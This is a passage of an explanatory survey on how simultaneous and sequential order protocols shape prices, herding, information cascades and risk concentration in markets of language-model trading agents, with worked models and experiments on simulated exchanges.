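# Simultaneous and sequential market protocols for language-model trading agents, and where coordination risk concentrates

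## What is a market protocol, and how does a language model trade under one?

A market protocol is the set of rules that determine who may act in a market and when, what each trader sees before acting, and how orders become trades. Economists have long studied how these rules shape prices among human traders. More recently, some traders have been large language models (LLMs), programs that answer a written prompt with text. An LLM trading agent receives market information and returns orders, which another program executes. Most of these agents trade in simulations, but some handle real money. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,505 accounts in which an LLM traded cryptocurrency for its owner over 21 days.

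When several agents share a market, the protocol determines how much each can learn from the others before committing to an order. A program may collect all the orders at once, or it may let the agents act in turn, each trading in the market as the previous agent left it.

### One decision, from prompt to trade

A language model receives market information only when a program calls it, and after answering it does nothing until the next call. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) includes the full prompt for one such call from a simulated stock market. The system prompt, which stays the same from round to round, gives the agent its role, in this case a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies. The user prompt lists the current market conditions and the agent's holdings, including a last price of $29, an expected dividend of $1.40 per share each round, 5% interest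 on cash, and the agent's 10,000 shares and $988,500 in cash.

The user prompt also contains the order book, which lists unmatched offers. An offer to buy is a bid, and an offer to sell is an ask. Both are usually limit orders, which specify the worst price the trader will accept. A market order has no price limit and trades at the best price available. In this book, the highest bid was for 1,900 shares at $28, and the lowest ask was for 4,400 shares at $29.

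The model replied in JSON, a structured text format that software can read. It valued the share at $28, predicted that the price would stay near $29, and ordered the sale of 1,000 shares at a limit of $29.50. The program then checks that the agent owns the shares and puts the order in the book. Orders there follow price-time priority, which means that the best price trades first and, among orders at the same price, the oldest trades first. Another 1,000 shares were already on offer at $29.50, so buyers would have to take 5,400 shares before reaching the speculator's order. The next prompt reports the new prices and the agent's new position, and the cycle repeats. *CrashGym* (2026), a simulator of market crashes, also uses price-time priority, and each trade there takes place at the price of the order that was already waiting.

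Two details of this cycle affect how to read the experiments, and the first is memory. A model retains nothing between calls unless the program puts it back into the prompt. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), the program copies in the note that the agent wrote one period earlier. In *LLM Trading* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues give each agent one file for plans and another for insights. If an agent writes a mistaken lesson in its file, that lesson is in the prompt again the next round.

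Software also checks the model's answer before it reaches the market, and may change it. If an agent bids for more than it can afford, the program in *Dissecting AI Trading* deletes the lowest bids until the agent's cash covers the rest. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) caps each order at five shares and can turn an unusable order into a decision to hold, so a recorded "hold" may be an attempted purchase that failed a check.

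### How orders become prices

The speculator's figure of $28 is the share's fundamental value, which is what an asset is worth given its expected payments. At 5% interest, $28 in cash earns $1.40 a round, the same as the share. Experimenters set this value so they can measure how far the market price strays from it. Henning and colleagues use an average dividend of 0.7 and the same interest rate, which gives 0.7 / 0.05 = 14, and they redeem every share for 14 at the end so that the value stays constant. Their prompt states the redemption price, whereas Lopez-Lira's speculator had to work out its valuation from the dividend.

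Price impact is how far the price moves per unit of net buying or selling. In the speculator's market, a sale of 1,900 shares would use up the best bid and leave the next one, at $27.50; a sale of 3,400 would bring the best bid down to $27. Some simulators replace the book with a formula. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use

P(t) = P(t−1) + δ × net(t) / N,

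where net(t) is the volume bought minus the volume sold in period t, N is the number of agents, and δ sets the impact. A small δ describes a deep market, which absorbs large orders with little movement, and a large δ a thin one. The impact need not stay constant. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) it starts at $0.0004 per share and rises up to fivefold as prices become more volatile, so that a sale of 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by as much as 60 cents in a turbulent one.

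Markets also differ in when they match orders. A call market, also called a batch auction, gathers orders over an interval and clears them together at one price. Henning and colleagues run one. For each price p that appears in an order, their program adds up the shares that buyers want at p or more, B(p), and the shares that sellers offer at p or less, A(p). The volume that could trade at p is the smaller of the two,

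V(p) = min(B(p), A(p)),

and the market price is the p with the largest V(p). Every trade in the round happens at that price.

In a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers can post or accept offers at any time, and a trade occurs as soon as two offers match. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a new bid that reaches the lowest ask trades immediately at the ask price. A bid between the highest bid and the lowest ask becomes the new highest bid, and any lower bid fails. The rules for sellers mirror these.

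Real exchanges use both simultaneous and sequential protocols. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews proposals to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. These auctions treat all orders within a short interval as simultaneous, which removes the advantage of being a microsecond faster. They also introduce delay, because no new transaction price can form between two clearings.

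### What each agent knows when it decides

Under the simultaneous protocol, all agents decide from the same market state, and none sees another's current order. In *ABIDES-MARL*, a simulator for agents that learn by trial and error, Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025) require that a decision in period n depend only on what was public at the end of period n−1 and any private information the trader holds. The agents need not decide at the same moment. The program in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) queries all bidders in parallel, but the protocol would still be simultaneous if it queried them one by one, provided that no bidder's prompt included an earlier bidder's current bid.

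Under the strictly sequential protocol, agents act one at a time, and each sees the market as the previous agents left it. In an invented example, an order book holds four bids for ten shares each, at $99, $97, $94 and $90. Agents A, B and C each own ten shares and follow the same rule, which is to sell everything if the best bid is at least $98 and otherwise hold. To ensure a sale, each seller sets its limit $5 below the best bid it sees.

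If the agents act in turn, A sells at $99, and B and C then see a best bid of $97 and hold. If they decide simultaneously, all three see $99 and sell. The prices they receive depend on how the program handles the orders. If it executes them in a queue, the three sales take the three highest bids. If it runs a call market, all thirty shares clear at $94, the price at which the most shares trade.

| Protocol | Best bid that B and C see | Shares sold | Sale prices | Best bid afterwards |
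|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly sequential | $97 | 10 | $99 | $97 |
| Simultaneous, orders executed in a queue | $99 | 30 | $99, $97, $94 | $90 |
| Simultaneous, call market | $99 | 30 | $94 for all | $90 |

Acting in turn protects the market here because B and C can see that the good price is gone. The result reverses if A always sells, while B and C sell only if the best bid drops below $98, as a trader with a stop-loss (a standing instruction to sell after a fall) would. Under the simultaneous protocol, B and C see a bid of $99, so only A sells. Under the sequential protocol, A's sale pushes the bid to $97, B's sale pushes it to $94, and then C sells too. Which protocol is safer therefore depends largely on whether a lower price makes the agents hold back or sell.

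The sequential sell-off also contains a pivotal decision, a single decision whose reversal would have changed the market outcome. If A had held, B and C would have held too, and no shares would have been sold. In the simultaneous sale of thirty shares, if one agent had held, the other two would still have sold their twenty. Risk concentration is the degree to which a loss or price error traces back to a few decisions rather than evenly to all of them. Risk is more concentrated in the sequential sell-off, although both sales end with a best bid of $90.

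### Mixed protocols

Many simulated markets fit neither definition neatly. In a common arrangement, agents decide simultaneously, but their orders are executed one at a time. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), whose agents are not language models, all agents observe the market and act simultaneously, and the program then shuffles their messages before matching them. Lopez-Lira also runs his market in rounds, because language models answer too slowly for real-time matching, and randomly orders each round's submissions. He calls the result a continuous double auction. The random order can determine who gets the better price, as in the second row of the table, but it gives no agent extra information.

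A market protocol that picks agents at random is still sequential, because randomness only sets the order in which they act, and an agent can face a market that earlier agents have changed. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), the program picks one agent at random at each time step and lets it place an order. Struski and colleagues choose at random among the agents that have not yet traded in the round. Li and Bandyopadhyay have 15 agents act one after another in an order fixed by a random seed.

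Groups may also move in turn, with simultaneous moves inside each group. In Cheridito and colleagues' design, ordinary traders first submit orders simultaneously. Market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell and profit from the difference between the two prices, then observe the total of those orders. Each market maker sets a quote without seeing the other quotes, so it has to guess what its rivals are doing.

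In asynchronous trading, agents decide at their own times while the market keeps moving, so an order may be based on an outdated market state. Language models are slow enough for this to matter. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that TradingAgents, a widely used open-source system in which several models confer before a trade, took more than 240 seconds per decision even in its fastest configuration, compared with less than a tenth of a second for conventional algorithmic trading. The paper's simulated agents therefore decide once every 240 seconds, on staggered clocks, in a market whose price changes every second. Barton and colleagues studied real-money accounts that worked similarly. The system called each agent about every five minutes and required exactly one action, which could be to buy, sell or observe. It made 7.5 million calls in 21 days, an average of about four a second,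 so other agents could trade while one model was still generating its answer.

A protocol designed to be simultaneous can become sequential by accident. Cheridito and colleagues point out that this can happen when several agents can each pause a simulator independently, because one of them may observe a state that already includes another's order from the same period. Their remedy is a single component that stops the market and collects every agent's observation before any agent acts.

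The word "round" therefore means different things in different papers. For Henning and colleagues it is one simultaneous submission and one clearing, for Li and Bandyopadhyay it is fifteen turns, and for Struski and colleagues it is up to 300 turns. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), a coordination test outside finance, uses "timestep" for a joint move in one condition and for a full circle of separate moves in the other. Many papers omit the details needed to tell what a round involves. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents in a closed loop, where the agent's actions count towards its measured results, and found that only 47 reported how orders were executed.

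### Coordination failure, herding, correlated trading and collusion

When a market of agents goes wrong, four different things may have happened, and they call for different evidence.

A coordination failure occurs when agents reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached if each had expected the others to act differently. Hasan and BusiReddyGari use a classic computer science puzzle in which five diners sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, every fork is taken and nobody eats, even though each diner made a reasonable first move. A bank run, in which depositors withdraw because they expect others to, has a similar structure.

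An agent herds when it copies what others did because they did it, against or without its own information. Suppose an agent values a share at $28 but sees three others buy at $29. If it then buys at $29 because it assumes they know something, it is herding. To herd, an agent has to observe what others did, even if only through the price. In a simultaneous round, it can't observe the others' actions in that round, but it can still copy what they did in the round before.

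Correlated trading consists of similar orders that come from shared models, prompts or data rather than from copying, so it can occur even when agents cannot observe one another. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, researchers gave three language models, in separate calls, the same invented headline about an accounting investigation. None could see what the others did, but all three usually sold, and when they did, they sold all or nearly all of their position. Ross and colleagues explain that independent errors tend to cancel out as more agents join a market, while shared errors remain.

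Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether agents are responding to one another or independently making the same choice. Barton and colleagues found that 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour on 1 March 2026, and they describe the behaviour as strongly social. They may be right, but all the accounts ran the same model and watched the same small market, so many might have bought at that hour even without any sign of what the others were doing. Testing this would require showing the same model the same news without the other agents' trades or the price movement those trades caused.

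Collusion occurs when traders on one side keep prices away from the competitive level to their joint gain. Suppose that two market makers both buy at $98 and sell at $102, and that either could still make a profit at $99 and $101. If each avoids the better quotes because it expects the other to match them, they are colluding, even if they have no agreement and have never exchanged a message. The prices alone do not prove collusion. Struski and colleagues observed language models often failing to reach the competitive price in an ordinary double auction, and they warn that high prices among such traders are harder to attribute to collusion than standard economic reasoning suggests.

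## What does theory predict when traders move at once and when they move in turn?

When several agents trade on the same gap between price and value, the protocol determines whether each one knows how much of the gap the others have already closed. A small price model in which every agent knows the value shows how much this matters. If agents have only private clues, earlier trades are also evidence about the value, and a separate economic theory, that of information cascades, describes what happens when later traders rely on that evidence.

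### Ten agents and one gap

The following model is illustrative and does not describe any real market. A share has a fundamental value of $100 and trades at $90, so the gap is $10. Each of n identical agents orders L shares for every dollar of gap it sees, and each share ordered moves the price by K dollars. If L is 25 and K is $0.01, an agent that sees a $10 gap buys 250 shares and raises the price by $2.50. Each agent's order therefore closes a fraction KL = 0.25 of the gap it sees.

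Under the simultaneous protocol, all n agents respond to the same gap and together move the price by nKL times that gap. One round gives

new gap = old gap × (1 − nKL).

With ten agents the multiplier is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. Together they buy 2,500 shares, which raises the price by $25 to $115 and moves the gap from $10 to −$15. In the next round the share is $15 too expensive, so each agent sells 375 shares. The price falls to $77.50, which leaves a gap of $22.50. Each round reverses the sign of the gap and makes it 50% larger.

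Under the strictly sequential protocol, the first agent buys 250 shares and leaves a gap of $7.50. The second responds to $7.50, buys about 188 shares and leaves $5.63. Every agent multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − KL, so a full round gives

new gap = old gap × (1 − KL)^n,

or 10 × 0.75^10 = $0.56. The first agent makes about 26% of the total price movement, the first three make 61%, and the last makes 2%. In the simultaneous round each agent makes 10%.

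The simultaneous market with n agents settles only if nKL is below 2. At KL = 0.25, the price swings before settling at $100 with seven agents, alternates between $90 and $110 forever with eight, and swings by growing amounts with nine or more. The sequential market settles whenever KL is below 2, regardless of the number of agents. The effect of the number of agents depends on the price rule. Ross and colleagues' rule divides net volume by the number of agents, which removes the effect.

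The ranking reverses when agents trade cautiously. If each closes only a tenth of the gap, ten simultaneous agents reach $100 exactly in one round, while ten sequential agents stop $3.49 short because the later ones see a smaller gap and order less. With ten agents, the sequential protocol leaves the smaller error only when KL exceeds about 0.126. The simultaneous overshoot therefore happens because agents don't account for each other's orders. Ordering a quarter of the gap is sensible for an agent trading alone, but an agent that knew nine others were about to do the same would order less.

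The ranking also reverses if the agents' trades push the price further from value, as stop-loss selling does. Suppose each agent sells 25 shares for every dollar the price is below $100. Starting from $90, ten agents selling at once push the price down to $65, while ten selling in turn push it down to about $7, because each sale widens the gap that the next agent responds to.

Published models use similar price rules. In *The price dynamics of common trading strategies*, Farmer and Joshi have traders observe the latest price and submit orders simultaneously. A market maker then fills all the orders at a new price that depends only on their net total. Farmer and Joshi derive this rule by requiring that two successive orders move the price as far as a single order equal to their sum. Their rule applies to the logarithm of the price, but the simpler rule above meets the same requirement, so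 under either rule a fixed set of orders leads to the same final price whether the market maker fills them together or one at a time. Any difference between the protocols must then come from agents changing their orders in response to what they see.

Farmer and Joshi also list reasons to distrust the exact numbers. Their market maker sets prices without regard to how many shares it accumulates, whereas real ones adjust prices to keep their holdings small. Several empirical studies they cite found that large orders move prices less than in proportion to their size. In such a market, ten orders arriving together would overshoot by less than the linear model predicts.

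Stability also depends on whether the agents' rule sets their orders or their holdings. The agents above place orders in proportion to the gap, while *Market force, ecology and evolution* analyses traders whose holdings are proportional to it. These traders sell some of what they bought as the gap narrows, so the price does not settle at the value even when their response is weak. The market becomes unstable once the response exceeds a threshold.

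None of this requires imitation. Weng (2026), in *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market*, found overshooting in a simulation with imitation switched off, although it occurred there because news reached some investors later than others.

### Learning from earlier trades

Now suppose that no trader knows the asset's value. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, study people who decide in a fixed order, each seeing all earlier choices but not the reasons for them. In a market version, each trader decides whether to buy an asset that costs 0.5 and is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. Each trader also receives a private signal, good or bad, which is right with probability p. An information cascade starts when a trader's best choice no longer depends on their own signal.

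Let p be 0.7 and let the asset be worth 1. The first trader follows its signal, so the second can infer that signal from the choice. If the second trader's own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If the two signals conflict, they cancel out and it tosses a coin. When the first two choices match, the third trader should copy them even if its own signal points the other way, because the two choices together are stronger evidence than that signal. The fourth trader therefore learns nothing new from the third's choice, so it and everyone after it copy as well.

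A right cascade starts if the first two traders both receive good signals, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. It also starts if the first receives a good signal, the second receives a bad one, and a coin toss leads the second to buy, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105. The total is 0.595, or p(p+1)/2 in general. A wrong cascade starts with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195, or (1−p)(2−p)/2. In more than half of wrong cascades, one of the first two traders had the right signal but the coin toss led to the wrong choice. In the remaining 21% of all cases, the first two choices differ and the third trader is in the same position as the first.

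If the queue is long enough, a correct cascade forms about 75% of the time and an incorrect one about 25%. Waiting for more evidence doesn't help, because cascades start early. Even when signals are barely better than chance, the probability that ten traders act without a cascade forming is below 0.1%.

Under the simultaneous protocol, each trader can only follow its own signal and is right 70% of the time. When many traders move in turn, the average trader does slightly better, but in a quarter of cases everyone after the first few is wrong. With eleven simultaneous traders, even a majority is wrong only 7.8% of the time.

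Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes an extreme case. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, and all of them initially believe that A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine have private signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, leaving only the slight initial preference for A, so she chooses A too. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All hundred end up at A. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone else. Banerjee calls this harm to later people a herd externality.

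Traders in these models gain nothing from conformity itself. In a bank run, by contrast, each withdrawal makes waiting more dangerous for the others, and in collusion, traders keep to a price because rivals could retaliate in later rounds.

A cascade is also fragile, because it reflects the evidence from only a few early choices, however many people have joined it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private signal can break it. They also calculate the probability that people are in the right cascade by the time the thousandth person decides, when signals are right 75% of the time. It is 0.81 without public information, 0.86 with an average of one public release, and 0.98 with an average of ten.

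The order in which traders move matters too. If the most accurate trader goes first, the second ignores its weaker signal and everyone follows the first. If the first is slightly less accurate than the rest, the second uses its own signal and later traders learn more. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be best for the least accurate people to decide first, though they can't easily see how such an order would arise on its own. A program that runs a market of language models could impose this order if its designer knew which models were least accurate.

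Both 1992 papers also suggest a mixed protocol. Banerjee shows that people who do not yet know their places in the queue may all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest keeping the first n actions hidden until the next person has chosen. The early traders then act simultaneously and reveal their signals, which gives later traders a better record to learn from. The disadvantage is that the early traders cannot learn from one another.

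### What changes when the price adjusts

The cascade example fixes the asset's price at 0.5, but in a real market, buying raises the price. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, show that this price adjustment prevents herding when traders are uncertain only about how a piece of news affects the asset's value.

The same 70% signals illustrate why. Suppose a market maker resets the price after each trade to the asset's expected value, given all the trades so far. Ignoring the difference between buying and selling prices, the first few purchases have these effects:

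| Purchases so far | Price | Value to a trader with a good signal | Value to a trader with a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

After two purchases, a trader with a bad signal still thinks the asset is probably worth 1. It would buy at a fixed price of 0.5, but it sells at 0.84 because that price already reflects the information in the earlier purchases, and its own signal lowers its estimate below the price. The same holds in every row, so each trade continues to reveal a signal.

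Herding returns when the market maker and the traders disagree about how much an earlier trade reveals. In Avery and Zemsky's model, the market maker is unsure whether there has been any news. Suppose traders know that there has been news, but the market maker suspects that the first two buyers had no special information and raises the price only to 0.60. A trader with a bad signal now values the asset at 0.70, so it buys despite its signal. Even so, the price need not be far wrong, because the market maker treats trades made during herding as weak evidence. If the market maker is also unsure how well informed the traders are, it can mistake a poorly informed herd for a well-informed crowd, and herding can misprice the asset substantially in the short run.

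Limiting traders to buying or not buying also matters, because such a coarse choice hides most of what a trader knows. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that behaviour generally converges to the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range. A trader who sees that an earlier agent bought 40 shares rather than 400 can learn something about how confident that agent was. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* reviews later models in which cascades can arise in financial markets even though prices carry information.

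Avery and Zemsky's result carries over to simulated markets only if the price adjusts correctly for what each trade reveals. Many simulators move the price by a fixed amount per share or match orders in a book, without calculating what a trade reveals. If a purchase moves the price too little, later agents have a reason to copy it, as in the example with a price of 0.60. If it moves the price too far, they have a reason to trade against it even when their own signals agree with the earlier buyer's. The result also assumes that traders revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for combining evidence with prior probabilities. A language model could herd where a Bayesian trader would not if it treats a rising price as further good news when the price already reflects that news.

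### Finding the pivotal decision

The replacement test can show whether a decision was pivotal. A researcher keeps everything before the decision unchanged, substitutes another decision, lets all later agents decide again in the resulting market, and compares the two outcomes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing the behaviour of LLM agents, describes the same approach, in which the difference between the two outcomes measures an event's effect.

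Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, apply a similar definition to teams of LLM agents that take turns on a shared task. They call an error decisive if correcting it turns failure into success, assuming that earlier steps stay the same and later steps adjust so that they are correct as well. A market test can't assume that later steps are correct. If one agent's sale leads two others to sell, the test has to establish what those two would have done after a different first move, including any mistakes.

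A researcher can test the effect of one order by replacing it. In a single simultaneous round, no other agent saw that order, so the other orders stand and only the price needs recalculating. In a sequential round, every later agent would have seen a different market, so the program has to query each of them again. Testing every decision in a round of 15 turns takes 14 + 13 + ... + 1 = 105 new model calls. One rerun of each test is not enough because language models can answer the same prompt differently, and 20 reruns of each bring the total to 2,100 calls. Under either protocol, the program also has to rerun any later rounds.

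Randomness also makes the results harder to interpret. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step by redrawing it from the same model, rerunning everything after it and comparing the distributions of outcomes. The rerun redraws the later steps too, so an early step can appear to matter when a later one made the difference. For example, a wrong cascade can start when the first trader has a bad signal and doesn't buy, and the second has a good signal but tosses a coin that comes up against buying. Redrawing the first decision doesn't change it, because that trader follows its signal. But the rerun tosses the second trader's coin again, which often changes the outcome, so the first decision seems just as important as the second.

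Shah's remedy is to select the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by more than sampling error, which in the example is the second trader's decision. When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest, which would be the first trader's. Both answers are defensible, because correcting the first choice would have helped and the second was the last chance to avoid the cascade. But a study that reports "the pivotal decision" needs to state which rule it used, since the rule alone can make risk appear earlier or later.

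Testing one decision at a time also gives misleading results when causes act jointly. If a crash requires two sales, cancelling either one prevents it, so each appears fully responsible and their effects add up to twice the crash. If either sale would have been enough, cancelling one changes nothing and both appear harmless. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages each decision's effect over the possible combinations of other decisions kept or redrawn. Shah tried it on an artificial process in which two steps had to go wrong together. It assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and the total for all steps was 0.909, against a true figure of 0.91. This shows that the arithmetic works when the causes are known, but not how well the method would handle dozens of traders who react to one another's prices.

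Reading a log takes much less work than rerunning a market, but it has been unreliable. Zhang and colleagues gave language models the records of failed team tasks and asked which agent and which step had caused the failure. The best method identified the agent 53.5% of the time and the step only 14.2%. Human experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) proposes predicting from the record which events matter most, then using a limited number of reruns on those. It still uses reruns as the standard for judging the predictions.

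### Where each protocol puts the risk

The results of a replacement test can be turned into a measure of risk concentration. Let D(i) be the size of the change in outcome when the researcher replaces decision i, and let s(i) be D(i) divided by the sum of all the D values. The concentration is then

C = s(1)² + s(2)² + ... + s(n)².

Economists use the same formula to measure how far a few firms dominate an industry. If all n decisions matter equally, C is 1/n. If one decision accounts for everything, C is 1. Applied to groups of ten in the examples above, it gives the following results:

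| Market | Replacement | Change in outcome | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, simultaneous | One agent places no order | Price changes by $2.50, whichever agent it is | 0.10 |
| Linear model, sequential | One agent places no order | Price changes by $0.19, whichever agent it is | 0.10 |
| Linear model, sequential | One agent moves the price $4 too far | Final price changes by $0.30 if it is the first agent, $4 if it is the last | 0.16 |
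| Wrong cascade after two bad signals | One trader makes the opposite choice | Chance of a lasting wrong cascade falls by 88 points for the first trader, 75 for the second and 0 for the rest | 0.50 |

The second row qualifies the earlier figure of 26%. The first sequential agent moves the price most, but it is no more pivotal than the others. If it places no order, the next agent sees the full $10 gap and buys more, and the final price is only 19 cents lower. An agent's share of the price movement is therefore a poor substitute for the replacement test. An outright mistake matters most when the last agent makes it, because no other agent can correct it before the round ends.

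The cascade gives the opposite result because later traders copy the first two instead of correcting them, so those two decisions determine the outcome for everyone. A deviation by the third trader changes nothing else, because Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that later people ignore departures from a cascade. Agents who trade away from value also magnify early mistakes. In the linear model with ten stop-loss sellers in sequence, a $4 mistake by the first seller grows to about $30 by the end of the round, while the same mistake by the last stays at $4.

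Theory therefore predicts that sequential trading concentrates coordination risk in early decisions when later agents treat an earlier trade, or the price movement it caused, as a reason to trade in the same direction. The effects of early mistakes fade when later agents trade against mispricing.

When agents trade simultaneously, each decision contributes equally to the effect, as the first row shows, but all the decisions depend on the price seen at the same moment. Suppose the ten agents in the linear model see an outdated price of $86 when the market is at $90. Each responds to a gap of $14 instead of $10, and together they push the price to $125 instead of $115. In a sequential market where only the first agent saw the outdated price, the error would change the final price by about 8 cents, because the other nine would each respond to the correct price at their turn.

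Acting in turn offers less protection if the agents share a false belief about the value, as agents built on the same model might. If all ten believe the share is worth $104, the sequential market settles close to $104, because each agent checks the price left by the previous one against the same untested belief. In the simultaneous market, agents with that belief push the price to $125.

A test of a simultaneous market should therefore replace both what the agents share and their individual orders. Shah's method lets a researcher change what an agent observed or swap its model from a chosen step onwards. In the simultaneous example, removing one agent's order changes the market price by $3.50, while correcting the outdated price that all ten agents saw changes it by $10. In a sequential market of imitators, changing one of the first two orders should often change the result.

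## What happens when only the order of moves is changed?

A clean test would put the same LLM trading agents in the same market twice, once deciding simultaneously and once in turn, and change nothing else. Searches in October 2026 found no such test. Most studies use a single protocol. Agents decide simultaneously in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning and colleagues, 2025) and in work by Ross and colleagues. They take turns in work by Li and Bandyopadhyay and by Struski and colleagues. Comparing results across these studies can't isolate the effect of the protocol, because they also differ in their models, assets and price rules.

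Several experiments come close to changing only the order of moves, including two on traders that follow fixed rules. These traders can't reinterpret their task when the protocol changes, so any difference in the results comes from how the market program runs them.

### Slow traders and outdated prices

*Which Trading Agent is Best?* (Rollins and Cliff, 2020) tests four well-known trading algorithms in two versions of a simulated continuous double auction. The simplest, ZIC, is one line of code. ZIP and AA adapt to the market as they trade. GDX plans ahead using a model of what other traders will accept, and it needs far more computation than the others.

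The original simulator, BSE, is strictly sequential. It picks a trader at random, gets an order from it, processes the order and sends every trader the result before it picks again. The market is paused while a trader calculates, so an algorithm that takes ten seconds uses no more simulated time than one that takes a millisecond.

In the modified simulator, TBSE, all the traders run in parallel. The processor switches rapidly between them and gives each about the same computing time, while the exchange handles orders as they arrive. A fast algorithm can start on its second order while a slow one is still working out its first.

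Rollins and Cliff tested the algorithms in pairs. For each pair, they ran 500 sessions at each of 19 ratios of one type of trader to the other, from 1:19 to 19:1. An algorithm won a session if its traders earned more on average.

| Pair | Wins in BSE (one at a time) | Wins in TBSE (in parallel) |
|---|---|---|
| AA and ZIC | AA 7,095, ZIC 2,405 | AA 7,370, ZIC 2,130 |
| AA and ZIP | AA 7,581, ZIP 1,739 | AA 4,383, ZIP 5,117 |
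| GDX and ZIC | GDX 5,517, ZIC 3,988 | GDX 4,300, ZIC 5,199 |
| GDX and ZIP | GDX 6,538, ZIP 2,962 | GDX 2,574, ZIP 6,926 |

Three of the four results reversed. GDX won 69% of its sessions against ZIP in the sequential market and 27% in the parallel one. (Two of the BSE rows don't add up to 9,500 sessions, but the discrepancies, of 180 and 5, are too small to change the winner.)

Rollins and Cliff attribute the reversals to outdated information. GDX calculates a good order for the last market state it received but, unlike in BSE, a faster trader may complete a trade before that order arrives, which can make the order less profitable than GDX calculated.

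The parallel simulator also changes how often each algorithm trades. In BSE every trader gets, on average, one chance per simulated second to place an order, whereas in TBSE faster algorithms get more chances than slower ones. The experiment doesn't separate this advantage from the advantage of fresher information. A researcher could separate them by limiting all the algorithms to the same number of orders while leaving their delays in place.

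The outcome also depended on the mix of traders. In the parallel market, AA still beat ZIP when AA traders were a small minority, but lost when they made up more than half. Between GDX and ZIC, whichever was in the minority tended to win under both protocols.

TBSE is an asynchronous market, not a simultaneous one. The experiment also measures who earns more, not whether prices stay close to value, so it doesn't show which protocol is more prone to crashes. Its lesson for language models is that a simulator that waits for each agent could rank a slow, careful model above a quick one that would beat it in a moving market, because the wait lets the slow model reason for minutes without penalty.

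### Five stocks and one budget

A program can also introduce an order that no trader chose. *The Impact of Sequential versus Parallel Clearing Mechanisms in Agent-Based Simulations* (Steinbacher, Steinbacher and Steinbacher, 2025) simulated 10,000 traders and five identical stocks, A to E. Each trader started with 200 in cash and ten shares of each stock, and every stock started at a price of 10. In each of 5,000 periods, traders guessed at random how much each price would change, up to 15% in either direction, and placed orders based on those guesses. They submitted all their orders before any trade took place, so they decided simultaneously.

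The two versions differ only in how the program completes the trades. The sequential version finishes all the trades in stock A, then all those in B, and so on, checking each time that the buyer still has enough cash. The parallel version works on all five stocks together, so trades in A alternate with trades in the others.

Suppose a trader can afford one share, wants each stock with probability 1/2, and gets no money from sales, which Steinbacher and colleagues also leave out of their proof. In the sequential program, it buys A with probability 1/2. It can buy B only if it didn't want A, so it buys B with probability 1/4. For C, D and E, the probabilities are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. Demand for the later stocks is therefore weaker, and their prices end up lower. This bias exists only because some traders run short of cash, since a trader who could afford all five would buy the same shares in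 either version.

The average final price barely changed, at 16.61 with sequential clearing and 16.94 with parallel clearing. But the standard deviation across stocks was 3.188 with sequential clearing and 0.241 with parallel clearing. With sequential clearing, the stocks' prices also followed alphabetical order, with A the most expensive and E the cheapest.

"Parallel" means different things in the proof and the program. In the proof, a trader can spend its whole budget on each of the five stocks, in effect spending the same money five times. The program prevents this by locking the accounts during each trade, so trades still happen one at a time, in a mixed order. The mixing removes most of the bias, and a sequential program that shuffled the stocks every period would probably remove much of it too.

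A similar error would be easy to miss in an experiment with language models. If LLM traders bid the price of stock A far above the prices of four identical stocks, a researcher might look for herding or for a bias in how the models read lists, even though the cause was the order in which the program processed the trades.

### Claiming forks at once or in turn

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the same language models under both protocols on the puzzle of the five diners who each need two forks, which isn't a market task. On each move a diner can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds or wait. A diner who gets both forks eats and puts them down. When the diners move simultaneously and two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered diner gets it. When they move in turn, each sees its two forks as the previous diners left them.

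Five language models played without exchanging messages, as did a set of agents that chose their moves at random. Each episode lasted up to 30 timesteps.

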